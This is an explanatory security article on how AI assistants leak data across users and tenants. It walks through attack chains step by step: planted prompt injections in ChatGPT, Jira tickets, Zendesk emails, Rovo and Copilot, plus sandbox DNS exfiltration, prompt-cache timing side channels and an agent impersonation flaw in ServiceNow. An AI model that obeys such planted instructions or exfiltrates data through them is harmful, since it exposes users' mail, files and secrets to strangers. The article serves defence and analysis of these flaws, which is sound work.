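Artifactory lets users attach *properties* to a stored package, which are labels containing text or other data. The credentials that containers used to fetch packages also let them set and read these properties (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*). A container in one account could write a message on a package for a container in another account to read. Check Point tried this with two accounts, and the second could read the message "moments later", according to the report as quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Longer messages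 had to be split into pieces and reassembled.

Least privilege would have prevented this, because fetching a package requires permission to read it, but not to write a label that other tenants can see.

Two accounts that exchange messages do no harm if both owners want to. To steal data, the attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's conversation (a later section explains why models follow such instructions). eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways of doing so. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained it, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that somebody else has configured. After that, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. The attack then went as follows:

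1. The attacker's container leaves a command in the properties of a package.
2. The victim sends a message, and ChatGPT starts on the answer.
3. Following the planted instruction, ChatGPT also runs code in the victim's container that fetches the command.
4. ChatGPT carries out the command, using whatever services the victim has connected.
5. The victim's container writes the result into the store, and the attacker's container collects it.

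In Check Point's demonstration, the command was to retrieve email from the victim's Gmail account. The victim got a normal answer to their question. The only sign of the theft was a label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared too late for the victim to refuse. The planted instruction only directed ChatGPT to the store, so the attacker could decide later what to ask for.

The attacker could steal only data that the victim's session could access. The demonstration used only Gmail, but Divya lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and earlier conversations as other possible sources. A victim who had connected no services would have exposed much less data.

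Gmail could not have detected the attack, because the request came from the victim's own session with the victim's own permission. The tenant boundary failed only at the store. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the store, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published. This closes one path, but any replacement needs either read-only credentials or properties that are kept separate for each account. To reduce the risk, eSecurity Planet recommends that users disconnect unneeded services and choose ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts and might have stopped the Gmail search.

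### Other gaps in sandboxes

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a different route, found earlier, from ChatGPT's containers to the public internet, which could carry a user's messages and uploaded files. It used DNS, the system that finds the numerical address behind a website's name. A container with no internet access may still be able to look up names, and a program can hide data in a name before looking it up. The lookup carries that data to whoever runs the server for that name. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

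*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reports that the same technique worked against the sandbox in Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, and that credentials were exposed there too. Operators can easily overlook DNS because it seems to be part of the machine's basic setup, so they may block every website but leave DNS open.

An operator can also put the isolation boundary in the wrong place. Until May 2024, each ChatGPT user had a separate container, but all the GPTs that one person used shared that container. Embrace The Red's security blog post *ChatGPT* showed that a GPT written by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another GPT, a flaw that testing isolation between two users would not have revealed.

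OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) repeats a Reddit user's unconfirmed claim that outsiders could run code in other tenants' sessions of Rovo, Atlassian's assistant.

### How a fast reply reveals somebody else's prompt

Shared caches expose much less than the package store did, but exploiting them doesn't require the attacker to plant an instruction or the victim to do anything unusual.

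Before a language model produces its first word, it processes the whole prompt. For every token it calculates intermediate results called keys and values, which in ordinary chat models depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same beginning therefore have the same results for that beginning. A *prompt cache* stores these results so that a later prompt with the same beginning can reuse them. The match has to be exact from the first token. If the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps", a prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the results for the first four words, and one that begins "A quick brown fox" can reuse none.

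Reusing the cached beginning of a prompt cuts waiting time by up to 73%, according to *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026). Anyone can easily measure this saving from outside by limiting the reply to one token and timing it. If all tenants share the cache, an unusually fast reply means that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how clearly response times can differ between cache hits and misses. In one run, the researchers sent the same 5,000-token prompt 25 times to an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers for use in searches. Six replies were cache hits and took between 0.032 and 0.039 seconds, while the other 19 took at least 0.076. The provider may have spread the requests over several servers with separate caches, which would explain why most repeats were slow.

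Suppose the example platform has four such servers, and the trial user has obtained a 5,000-token draft contract. The trial user wants to know whether the law firm is working on it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody there has recently put it into the assistant. If so, one of the four servers has it in its cache, and a new request has a 25% chance of reaching that server. If nobody has sent the draft, perhaps one reply in a thousand is that fast by accident. The trial user sends the draft and gets a reply in 0.035 seconds. The chance that somebody else had sent it is now:

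```
            0.10 × 0.25
-----------------------------------  =  about 97%
 (0.10 × 0.25)  +  (0.90 × 0.001)
```

A slow reply would have lowered the estimate only from 10% to about 8%, because the request could have gone to the wrong server. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the trial user's own request has put the draft into a cache and the next fast reply may come from that copy.

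The attack also works only if everything before the draft, such as the platform's standard instructions, is identical in both prompts. Even then, the fast reply doesn't identify the sender. It points to the law firm only if hardly anyone else could have had the draft.

### An audit of seventeen providers

Gu and colleagues used the same time difference to find out which companies shared caches between customers. For each model, they compared two sets of 250 response times. To produce cache hits, a "victim" account sent a prompt, and an "attacker" account then sent a second prompt with the same first 95%. To produce cache misses, the attacker's account sent a new prompt. The prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters, so no real customer could have sent the same text.

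If no cache connects the two accounts, both sets of times follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues used a statistical test to measure the difference between the two sets, and accepted a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They first tested a single user in both roles, then two users in one organisation where the provider allowed it, and finally users in different organisations. The most expensive tests of chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each, so an attacker or a curious customer could afford to run one.

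Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache across all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for its embedding model, which converts text to numbers. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

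The audit could miss a cache because it relied on response times. DeepSeek's service reported how many of each request's tokens came from its cache, but its response times did not differ between cached and uncached requests. The reported counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and correcting documentation. Policies may have changed since late 2024, so a customer with sensitive prompts should check the current documentation to see whether the provider commits to a cache per user, per organisation or neither.

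A promise of one cache per organisation can also fail to protect the example platform's tenants. If the operator rents its model from a provider and sends every request under one account, the provider treats all the tenants as one organisation. The furniture maker, the law firm and the trial user then share a cache, even though the provider has kept its promise. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines this problem in relays, services that pass their customers' requests to model providers under pooled credentials. It relies mainly on the cached-token counts that providers report, which network delays don't affect. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits similar gateway services. A platform that rents its model has to use a separate account for each tenant or, if the provider supports it, identify the tenant in each request.

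Some systems also store finished answers and return them when a later question is similar enough. If tenants share this cache, one tenant could receive an answer based on another's documents, even without measuring response times.

### From confirming a text to recovering one

The trial user in the example already had the contract. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. In principle, an attacker could recover it one word at a time by keeping each guess that gets a slightly faster reply. Gu and colleagues tried to develop such an attack against real services and failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong guess makes all later guesses useless. Detection also fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens. An earlier simulation by Song and colleagues had recovered prompts, but it ran without network delays and needed more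 than 200 measurements for each token.

Later attacks are stronger. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes PROMPTPEEK, a 2025 attack that recovers full prompts from the cache of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. If attackers know a form that many customers fill in, they need to guess only a missing name or date, which *CacheSolidarity* (2026) gives as a target of such attacks. The same paper found that the leak depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the load and the hardware, but Gu and colleagues had seen no clear effect of model size when they compared models at one provider.

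The best evidence from commercial services shows that outsiders could confirm a long text they already had. The evidence that they could recover a text they didn't have comes mainly from simulations and from open-source software such as SGLang. An operator that runs this software with a shared cache should take those results seriously, because it may be using the same program the researchers attacked.

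### What separate caches cost

The simplest fix is to stop tenants from sharing a cache. The operator can give each tenant a separate part of the cache, or its own *cache salt*, a value included in the key for each stored text. Requests with different salts never match, so a fast reply can only reveal a text from the same tenant.

Researchers disagree about how much separating caches reduces performance. Gu and colleagues expected even a separate cache for each user to keep many of the benefits of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Yan and Zhang tested a system where different users do send such prompts. Separating the caches made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and several times longer on smaller models as load increased.

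Both can be right, because the extra processing and delay from separate caches depend on how much the tenants' prompts have in common and how often each tenant sends requests. Suppose every prompt on the example platform begins with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, the cache keeps them for five minutes, and 1,000 tenants are active. A shared cache processes those tokens once in five minutes. Separate caches process them up to 1,000 times, for a total of up to three million tokens. A tenant that sends 100 requests in that time hardly notices the delay, because only one request is slow, but a trial user who sends a single request always experiences it.

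Most of this loss is avoidable. The operator's standard instructions are the same for everyone, so a cache hit on them reveals nothing about another tenant. Yan and Zhang likewise treat public templates as safe to share. The platform can put its standard text first, keep one cached copy of the results for all tenants, and use separate caches for everything after it. The remaining loss comes from private text that two tenants happen to have in common, where reusing the cached results would reveal something about one tenant to the other.

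Other defences try to keep more of the cache shared. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), classifies stored text and separates only what looks sensitive. Yan and Zhang object that one misclassified text leaks completely. Their own system, Mirage, leaves the cache shared and delays replies instead. An attacker guessing a secret has to send many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users seldom do. Mirage counts these continuations and, once there are too many, holds back replies so that a hit takes as long as a typical miss. It delays the rest of the reply by the same amount. Cache hits still save computation, so the operator can serve up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. In tests with three published attacks, their success rate fell almost to the level of guessing.

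Mirage would not have stopped the trial user with the contract, because that attack takes one request and Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide what the first few requests reveal. A delay also doesn't help if the provider reports the number of cached tokens. On a platform that serves law firms, just confirming that somebody has a particular document may be damaging, so separate caches for private text are safer.

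If each tenant has its own cache, colleagues within a tenant still share one. The furniture maker's guest could learn from a fast reply that somebody in the company had recently sent the assistant a particular redundancy plan. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this. Gu and colleagues suggest that, if the provider separates caches only by organisation, a company can set up separate organisations for groups of employees who shouldn't see each other's information.

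## Whose authority does an AI assistant act with?

The credential attached to each tool call determines which files an AI assistant may open. A separate cache for each user hides one colleague's prompts from another but does not affect this access. When the furniture maker's recruiter asks an assistant what cabinetmakers earn, the personnel system applies the permissions of the credential's owner. The owner could be the recruiter, the colleague who built the assistant, the assistant itself or the company that runs the platform.

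### Four arrangements

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user from agents that run with no active user. An agent that sorts job applications every night, for example, has no active user whose permissions it can use, so its designer has to give it authority from another source.

The differences show when something goes wrong. Suppose a hidden line in a CV tricks the assistant into looking for the furniture maker's salary list and sending out whatever it finds (the next section explains how this happens). The administrator who built the assistant is allowed to open the salary list, but the recruiter is not. The last column of the table assumes that the personnel system records only the credential's owner.

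| The assistant acts as | What limits it | What it exposes when misled | Who appears in the personnel system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who asks | The recruiter's permissions | CVs and anything else the recruiter may open, but not salaries | The recruiter |
| The person who built it | The administrator's permissions | The salary list, whoever asks | The administrator, whoever asked |
| A service account of its own | Whatever the company granted that account | The salary list, if the account may read it | The assistant, but not the person who asked |
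| A credential of the platform | Whatever the operator's software may open | Possibly other tenants' files too | The platform, perhaps without the tenant or the assistant |

Acting as the user is the safest of the four when a person makes the request, because the assistant can't give anyone access they lacked before. But if the assistant is misled during a single request, it can still reach everything the recruiter can open. This option also produces the most misleading log, because if the assistant mails CVs to a stranger, the entry looks exactly as if the recruiter had sent them.

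The remedy is to record both the agent's identity and the user's. According to *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, Google Cloud's logs show both identities when the agent acts for a user, and only the agent's when it acts on its own authority. An Internet-Draft (2026) at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes the same for agents in general. It would also have the service consider the user when deciding whether to allow a request. The reason, according to Surapani and colleagues, is that a person should be able to trace each consequential action to the human who delegated it, and to contest it afterwards.

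The platform's own log can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists what OpenAI records about the agents that companies build in ChatGPT, including the start of each run, each call to a connected service, and the step that determines which credential the call uses. An investigator at the furniture maker could match these entries with the personnel system's log if both contain a common identifier or reliable times.

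### An agent that acts as its builder

Office workers use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents, usually without programming. Microsoft (2026) lists ten mistakes its security staff repeatedly find in these agents. One is letting an agent run on its builder's credentials, which gives every user the builder's permissions. Builders often choose this setting for convenience during testing and leave it in place when they publish.

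Builders don't always choose whose credentials a tool uses. Microsoft writes that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but in the same article it explains the mistaken use of the builder's credentials by noting that they are the default for "certain tools". According to Microsoft's product documentation, connectors and flows use the end user's credentials by default, and a scan warns builders who change this. An administrator therefore has to check each tool rather than rely on a general statement about defaults.

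The builder's permissions also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the furniture maker promotes a support worker to head of personnel, an agent that the worker had built to answer questions about laptops may gain access to the salary list. Nobody has edited the agent, so a review of changes to agents would miss the new access.

An agent in ChatGPT can use either the account of the person running it or a shared connection, but in Slack, a workplace chat service, it generally has to use a shared one. OpenAI says this is because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. If the agent's builder uses a personal account for the shared connection, everyone in the channel can act through that account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* repeatedly warns of this and recommends a service account with only the access the job needs.

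The same guide describes *action constraints*, rules that limit what an agent may ask a connected app to do, such as sending email only to one company's addresses. These constraints don't filter what the app returns. A builder can forbid searches for "confidential", but a permitted search can still return an email that contains it. A narrower credential would have blocked access to that email.

Other products don't let people act under the builder's identity. When someone shares a scheduled ChatGPT task that uses Slack, each recipient makes a separate copy under their own Slack account, and the link transfers no credentials, according to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*. Gumloop, which sells a platform for building agents, can run a Slack agent under a new service account that starts with no connected apps and can't use the administrator's. This default is safe but inconvenient, because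 the agent's tools don't work until somebody connects them, which most people get wrong at first, according to Gumloop's documentation.

### One secret, an email address and a helpful agent

An assistant that acts as the user is only as safe as the check on the user's identity. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT requests and other internal work, and each customer has its own installation. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let a stranger use a customer's AI agents while posing as any of that customer's employees.

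AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* traces the flaw to mechanisms built for ServiceNow's chatbot, which employees can message from outside services such as Slack. For each message, the software must identify the service that sent it and the employee who wrote it. The service proves its identity with a secret, and a feature called auto-linking then matches the writer to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow reused both mechanisms when it built connections for outside AI agents to talk to its own.

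The attack on those connections went as follows:

1. The attacker presents the secret. ServiceNow had shipped the same one to every customer, so it worked wherever the connections were active.
2. The attacker supplies an administrator's email address. Auto-linking asked for no password or second factor, and the software treated the rest of the conversation as the administrator's.
3. Through the chatbot, the attacker starts an AI agent. An internal workflow could start any active agent that the supposed user had permission to run, even one that the customer had never made available in a chat.
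4. The attacker chooses an example agent that came with the product and could create records in any table.
5. The agent creates a new user account, then a second record that gives this account the administrator's role.
6. The attacker resets the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and signs in.

The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, but it asked in the conversation that the attacker had opened while posing as the administrator, so the attacker could approve the requests. Approval would have helped only if the request had reached the real administrator by another route.

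None of these faults would have been nearly so serious alone.

| Fault | What it allowed by itself | What it added to the others | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same secret for every customer | Messages to the chatbot from an unidentified outsider | One secret worked against many customers | ServiceNow changed the secret |
| Linking by email address alone | Nothing, for an attacker without the secret | The outsider became any chosen employee | AppOmni advises customers to require a second factor |
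| A workflow that started agents nobody had deployed | Nothing, for a user without permission to run them | The false employee could act as well as send messages | AppOmni advises customers to switch off unused agents |
| A stock agent that could write to any table | Nothing, for an outsider who couldn't start it | A short conversation produced a permanent administrator's account | ServiceNow removed the agent |

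Costello judged the risk from the first two faults together to be fairly small. An attacker could have written to the support staff as a trusted colleague and asked for a favour, but the replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control. Through the agents, however, an attacker could use the same faults to take control of the whole installation. The attack was easy to repeat because the identifiers of the stock agent and the administrator's role did not vary between customers.

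Changing the secret shut out anyone who knew the old one. But an email address is still enough to identify an employee, so a thief who obtained the new secret could impersonate employees wherever the customer hasn't required a second factor. Removing the stock agent eliminated a ready-made way to create an administrator, but customers can build agents that are just as powerful. AppOmni therefore calls both repairs "point-in-time fixes".

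ServiceNow repaired the installations it hosts by 30 October, a week after the report, and customers who run the software themselves had to install updates. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That classification fits the stock agent well but not the linking rule, and no outsider could have become an administrator without that rule. Nobody had seen the flaw exploited when it became public in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

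### The default account in Vertex AI

ServiceNow's agent had too much power over one product's tables. Google's cloud had a similar problem with the account that customers' agents ran under. Vertex AI, since renamed, includes a service that runs agents on Google's machines. By default, an agent there used a *service agent*, a service account that Google creates and manages for each *project*, the unit in which a customer keeps its cloud resources. Within a project, all agents that kept the default shared this account.

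*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, XM Cyber, January 2026) reported that a user with permission to update an agent on a Google service could add code to one of the agent's tools and collect the service agent's credential. The user could then read every chat session, the agents' stored memories, and files in the project's storage. In a related Google service for large computing jobs, a user with a role meant only for viewing could open a command line with full control of a machine and take a more powerful credential from it. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

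In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes building an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the machine's metadata service. Wiz had used the same kind of internal address at Hugging Face. When the researchers deployed the agent in their own project and called it, they got a credential that gave read access to all the data in every storage bucket there, whether or not the agent's job involved any of it.

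The account also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own resources. They downloaded private container images that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open, listed others they hadn't known about, and read deployment files in the Google-managed project that ran their agent. Google confirmed that the account couldn't alter production images, so an attacker couldn't have planted code in other customers' agents this way. Unit 42 doesn't report access to another customer's data.

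The credential's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. But to open somebody's mail, the account also needs a permission that Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 considers that missing permission an effective boundary and the broad scopes a latent risk.

The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, so their test doesn't show that an instruction in a document could make a benign agent do the same thing. That would depend on whether the benign agent had a tool that could run code or reach the metadata service. The more direct danger is that a customer installs a ready-made malicious agent from a stranger. If that agent ran under an account with narrow permissions, it could steal only what its job required it to access.

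Google has changed its advice since January. After Unit 42's report, it revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and recommended that customers replace the default with their own service account. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended a separate identity for each agent. An agent with its own identity starts with permission to call models and write logs, and can open only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. This would have prevented one agent's credential from opening all the other agents' conversations. But the shared service agent was still the default in June, so developers who didn't follow the recommendation got an account with broad access.

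The separate identities are also harder to steal. Google Cloud ties each token to the agent's certificate, so a token copied to another machine doesn't work. This doesn't help when the agent itself is misled, because it then uses a valid token from the right machine and can do anything its permissions allow.

### Checking permissions during a search

An assistant with the right identity can still show a document the user isn't allowed to see if its search ignores that identity. To answer a question from a company's files, a platform usually divides the files into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and gives the best few to the model. It can check the user's permissions before or after ranking the passages.

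Suppose the furniture maker has 10,000 passages, the recruiter may read 2,000 of them, and the model receives ten. The recruiter asks what cabinetmakers earn. If the platform checks the recruiter's permissions before ranking, it searches only those 2,000 passages and gives the model the ten best matches, which might include pay ranges from old job advertisements.

If the platform checks permissions after ranking, it first picks the ten best of all 10,000 passages. Nine come from the salary list, so it discards them and the model gets one. It never considers the job advertisements, which rank eleventh and lower. The platform could start with more candidates, and fifty would contain ten permitted passages on average if those were spread evenly through the ranking. They aren't spread evenly when somebody asks about a sensitive subject, because the confidential files match best.

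Checking permissions after the search can also leak information. The search software has already handled the nine forbidden passages and may have left copies in a log or cache. If the platform tells the user that it hid nine results for "redundancies at the Leeds workshop", it reveals that passages on the subject exist. In either design, the check has to happen before the model receives the text, because permissions apply to documents, and once a model has combined several documents into a paragraph, software can't reliably tell which sentence came from which.

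Checking permissions first would be slow if the system had to check 10,000 passages against the document store for every question, so the search index typically keeps a copy of each document's access list. These copies go out of date, as a connector's do, so a recruiter who loses access to a redundancy plan at nine in the morning can still search it until the index next copies the lists.

Some permission changes are easy to miss. An access list may name a group instead of its members, so the platform also needs a current membership list for the group. If somebody moves a folder, every file inside may inherit new permissions even though no file has changed. An index that updates only when files are edited would keep the old access lists.

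The two checks work well together. The platform filters by the copied lists, ranks what remains, and then checks with the document store whether the user may currently open each of the top ten results. If the store doesn't respond, the platform leaves that result out. The second check blocks the recruiter who lost access at nine. It can't help a colleague who gained access at nine, because the first filter has already excluded the plan, but that colleague will notice the omission and report it.

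Rechecking access to a document doesn't protect text already copied or summarized from it. If the assistant saved a summary of a redundancy plan in its memory, the summary has no access list unless the platform gave it one. The platform has to store the source's identifier with the summary and recheck access to the source before each use.

### A question asked in front of others

All of these checks concern the person who asks. Suppose the furniture maker's finance director asks the assistant why staff costs rose this quarter, in a channel with forty colleagues who can't open the salary list. The director may open it, so every check succeeds, and the assistant's reply reveals to the whole channel that most of the increase was one manager's raise.

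*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a slightly different case from an OpenID Foundation white paper. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel under the officer's own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent reads the executives' salaries and posts them. The fault was in giving the agent the officer's credentials, because an agent acting as the analyst couldn't have opened the file. Acting as the user doesn't help when the finance director asks, because the agent then has the director's access.

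Kolhe blames the standard way of delegating access to apps, which assumes that an app returns data to the person who authorised it. He proposes that the platform work out who will see the answer before it retrieves anything, and retrieve only what all of them may read. He finds the same gap in four serious vulnerabilities of 2025, including ServiceNow's. ServiceNow's fits poorly, because its software wrongly identified the person asking as an administrator, who would have passed a check on the audience. Kolhe builds the agent security business at Okta, which sells identity software, but his argument about channels doesn't depend on those four cases.

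His proposal can be written with sets. Suppose there are four documents:

- A, the finance director's notes on a possible merger
- B, the quarterly staff budget
- C, the salary list
- D, a maintenance log that the agent needs for other work

The director may read A, B and C. The agent's own account may read B, C and D. The question about staff costs needs B and C. The only one of the four that everybody in the channel may read is B. The platform keeps what the sets have in common, their *intersection*, written ∩:

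```
director ∩ agent ∩ task   =  {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} ∩ {B, C}  =  {B, C}
... ∩ everyone present    =  {B, C} ∩ {B}                    =  {B}
```

The director may not read the maintenance log (D), so the agent may not use it on the director's behalf, which would make it a confused deputy. The agent's own permissions rule out the merger notes (A), even though the director could open them. Limiting access to what the task needs removes nothing more here, but it would matter if the administrator later gave the agent access to A. In a private conversation, the agent could use B and C. In the channel, it may use only B, so it can say that workshop costs rose by 4% but not whose pay went up.

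Before retrieval, the platform has to apply the last step. If the model reads C but is instructed to quote only B, details from C can still appear in the answer. Kolhe therefore wants the credential for that one request to be unable to open C. Scanning the finished answer for sensitive data is a useful second safeguard, but it happens after the model has read the salary list.

"Everyone present" has to mean everyone who can read the channel, including guests and people who are offline. It should also include people who join later and scroll back, but a check at the time of posting can't account for them. A platform can hide older answers from new members or accept that the rule covers only those who could read the channel when the answer was posted. Memory raises the same problem. The agents that OpenAI describes keep one memory per Slack channel, so a new member could ask about something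 the agent stored before they joined.

A shared connection carries the permissions of one account, so the agent can't use it to find out what each of the forty colleagues may read. The platform needs a separate list that matches Slack users to accounts in the document store. Without one, the furniture maker can manually limit the channel's service account to documents that every member may open, but somebody then has to review those limits whenever a member joins.

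### When nothing is left to show

Adding people to a channel can shrink the intersection of its members' permissions but never enlarge it. If each of 200 members independently has a 99% chance of being able to open a document, the chance that all of them can open it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real permissions usually follow groups, so they aren't independent, but one member without access is still enough to remove a document from the intersection.

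The furniture maker's guest is such a member. This outside recruiter may open only the folder of job descriptions, but somebody has added them to a company-wide channel. An employee asks there how many days of leave new staff get. The answer is in the handbook, which everyone in the channel except the guest may read. Under the rule, the assistant can use only the job descriptions, so it cannot answer this harmless question.

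The assistant can still answer the employee in a private message, because the employee is the only reader and is allowed to see the handbook. If this happens often, the furniture maker can move the guest to a smaller channel or decide that guests may read the handbook. Either is better than letting the assistant ignore a member who seems unimportant when it decides what to share, because the same exception would apply to a question about redundancies. The public notice should be the same every time, such as "I've replied privately", so that it doesn't reveal which questions involve confidential files.

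A harder objection is that the rule restricts an answer as tightly as the document behind it. The finance director might ask in the channel whether hiring is within budget. The assistant needs the salary list to answer, though a plain "yes" may reveal nothing colleagues shouldn't know. But software can't safely assume that. If the company hired only one person this quarter, a few such answers could let colleagues work out that person's salary.

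Here the assistant can send its answer to the director, who reads it and decides whether to post it. The intersection limits only what the assistant discloses on its own, so a person with the authority to release a fact can still do so, and the log records their name. Permission to read a document doesn't always include permission to share its contents, so for the salary list the company might also require the consent of whoever is responsible for it. This makes the assistant slower in large channels. If a company finds the delay intolerable, using smaller channels is probably a better solution than weakening the rule.

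## How do an outsider's words come to be carried out with an insider's access?

The rule about channels protects data from people who can read the channel, but it doesn't address outsiders whose text the assistant reads, such as the applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. If the model follows that instruction, the resulting tool calls use the recruiter's permissions.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization. The assistant has permission to read the CV, but nobody has given the applicant permission to choose what the assistant does next. The damage depends much more on what the recruiter's credential lets the assistant open and change than on how cleverly the applicant wrote the line.

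### From a support ticket to internal data

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated the problem for the security company Cato Networks in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work. One version lets a company's customers file support tickets through a web portal. In May 2025 Atlassian released a connector that lets AI models read and change Jira data. It uses MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software.

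In the demonstration, an outsider files a ticket containing instructions for an AI model. A support engineer later uses Claude through the connector to handle the ticket. Claude follows the instructions, collects internal data that the engineer can see, and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider reads it.

| Step | Who acts | Whose permission applies | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
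| File the ticket | The outsider | The outsider's | The portal accepts tickets from customers |
| Read the ticket | The assistant | The engineer's | The engineer's job is to read tickets |
| Read other internal data | The assistant | The engineer's | The engineer may open it |
| Write the data into the ticket | The assistant | The engineer's | The engineer may reply to tickets |
| Read the reply | The outsider | The outsider's | It is the outsider's own ticket |

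The outsider never uses the connector, and no step breaks a permission rule. The assistant has become a confused deputy. To refuse the third or fourth step, Jira would need a record that the outsider's text had prompted it, and ordinary permission systems don't keep one.

Waizel and colleagues staged the attack themselves and report no real victim. Cato also sells software for controlling how companies use AI. But support portals like the one the attack used are common, and the researchers found many companies' portals with an ordinary web search.

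### Willison's three conditions

The programmer Simon Willison cited the demonstration on his blog as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that has all three can leak data in this way. Atlassian's connector had all three by itself, because it could read internal records, read tickets from the public, and post replies the public could see. Willison considers any such connector "insecure by design".

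He recommends having a person confirm any reply that an attacker might be able to read, to keep data from leaking. Waizel and colleagues suggest a broader rule that blocks or reports every tool call that creates, adds or edits something. In a note to its customers, Atlassian names prompt injection as a risk and advises them to give an AI only the access it needs, approve its changes and log its actions. The note also describes connecting an AI to Atlassian's products as the customer's choice.

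The same attack can work through a combination of other companies' products. Willison (2025) describes an attack by Zenity on Cursor, an AI programming tool. Companies often connect Zendesk, a customer support product, to Jira so that an incoming email automatically becomes a ticket, so an attacker only has to send an email. Zenity's ticket contained instructions that made Cursor search the company's code for a secret and send it to an outside website. Instead of using a word like "password", Zenity called the secret a "rotten apple" and described what one looks like, so a filter that searches for suspicious words would probably have missed the instructions.

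On the example platform, the recruiter's assistant reads CVs from strangers and can open other applicants' files. Taking away its email tool would not remove the third condition, because a calendar invitation also delivers text to its recipients.

The conditions describe data theft, but an attacker who wants to alter or destroy something doesn't need a way to send data out. Waizel and colleagues describe such an attack but don't demonstrate it. An attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account files a request containing instructions to add a comment with a link to a malicious page to every open Jira issue. Stopping data from leaving would not prevent this, but requiring approval for edits might.

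### Two attacks on Rovo and two on Copilot

Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, searches Jira, the document store Confluence, and any other services a company connects, such as Slack or Microsoft 365. In August 2026, two security companies published separate ways to make it send out what it found. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) put the attacker's instructions in a link, and PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* put them in a document.

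Microsoft 365 Copilot had similar flaws. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an email attack that Aim Security discovered. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes another attack that begins with a link.

| Attack | Where the instructions were | What the victim did | How the data left | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RovoBlast | In a link to Rovo | Clicked the link | Rovo contacted the attacker's server | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |
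| Document attack on Rovo | In an uploaded file | Uploaded the file and asked Rovo to organise Jira tickets | Rovo opened a web address that contained the data | Open on 5 August 2026, with no fix confirmed by 8 August |
| EchoLeak | In an email | Asked Copilot a question about work | The victim's software loaded an image through Microsoft Teams | Fixed in May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | In a link to Copilot's search page | Clicked the link | The victim's browser loaded an image through Bing | Fixed by June 2026 |

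In most of these routes, the assistant puts stolen text into a web address. When software requests that address, the server's owner can see all of it. According to The Hacker News, the RovoBlast demonstration took a private key from a Confluence page. The SearchLeak demonstration took only an email's subject line, but subject lines sometimes contain login codes.

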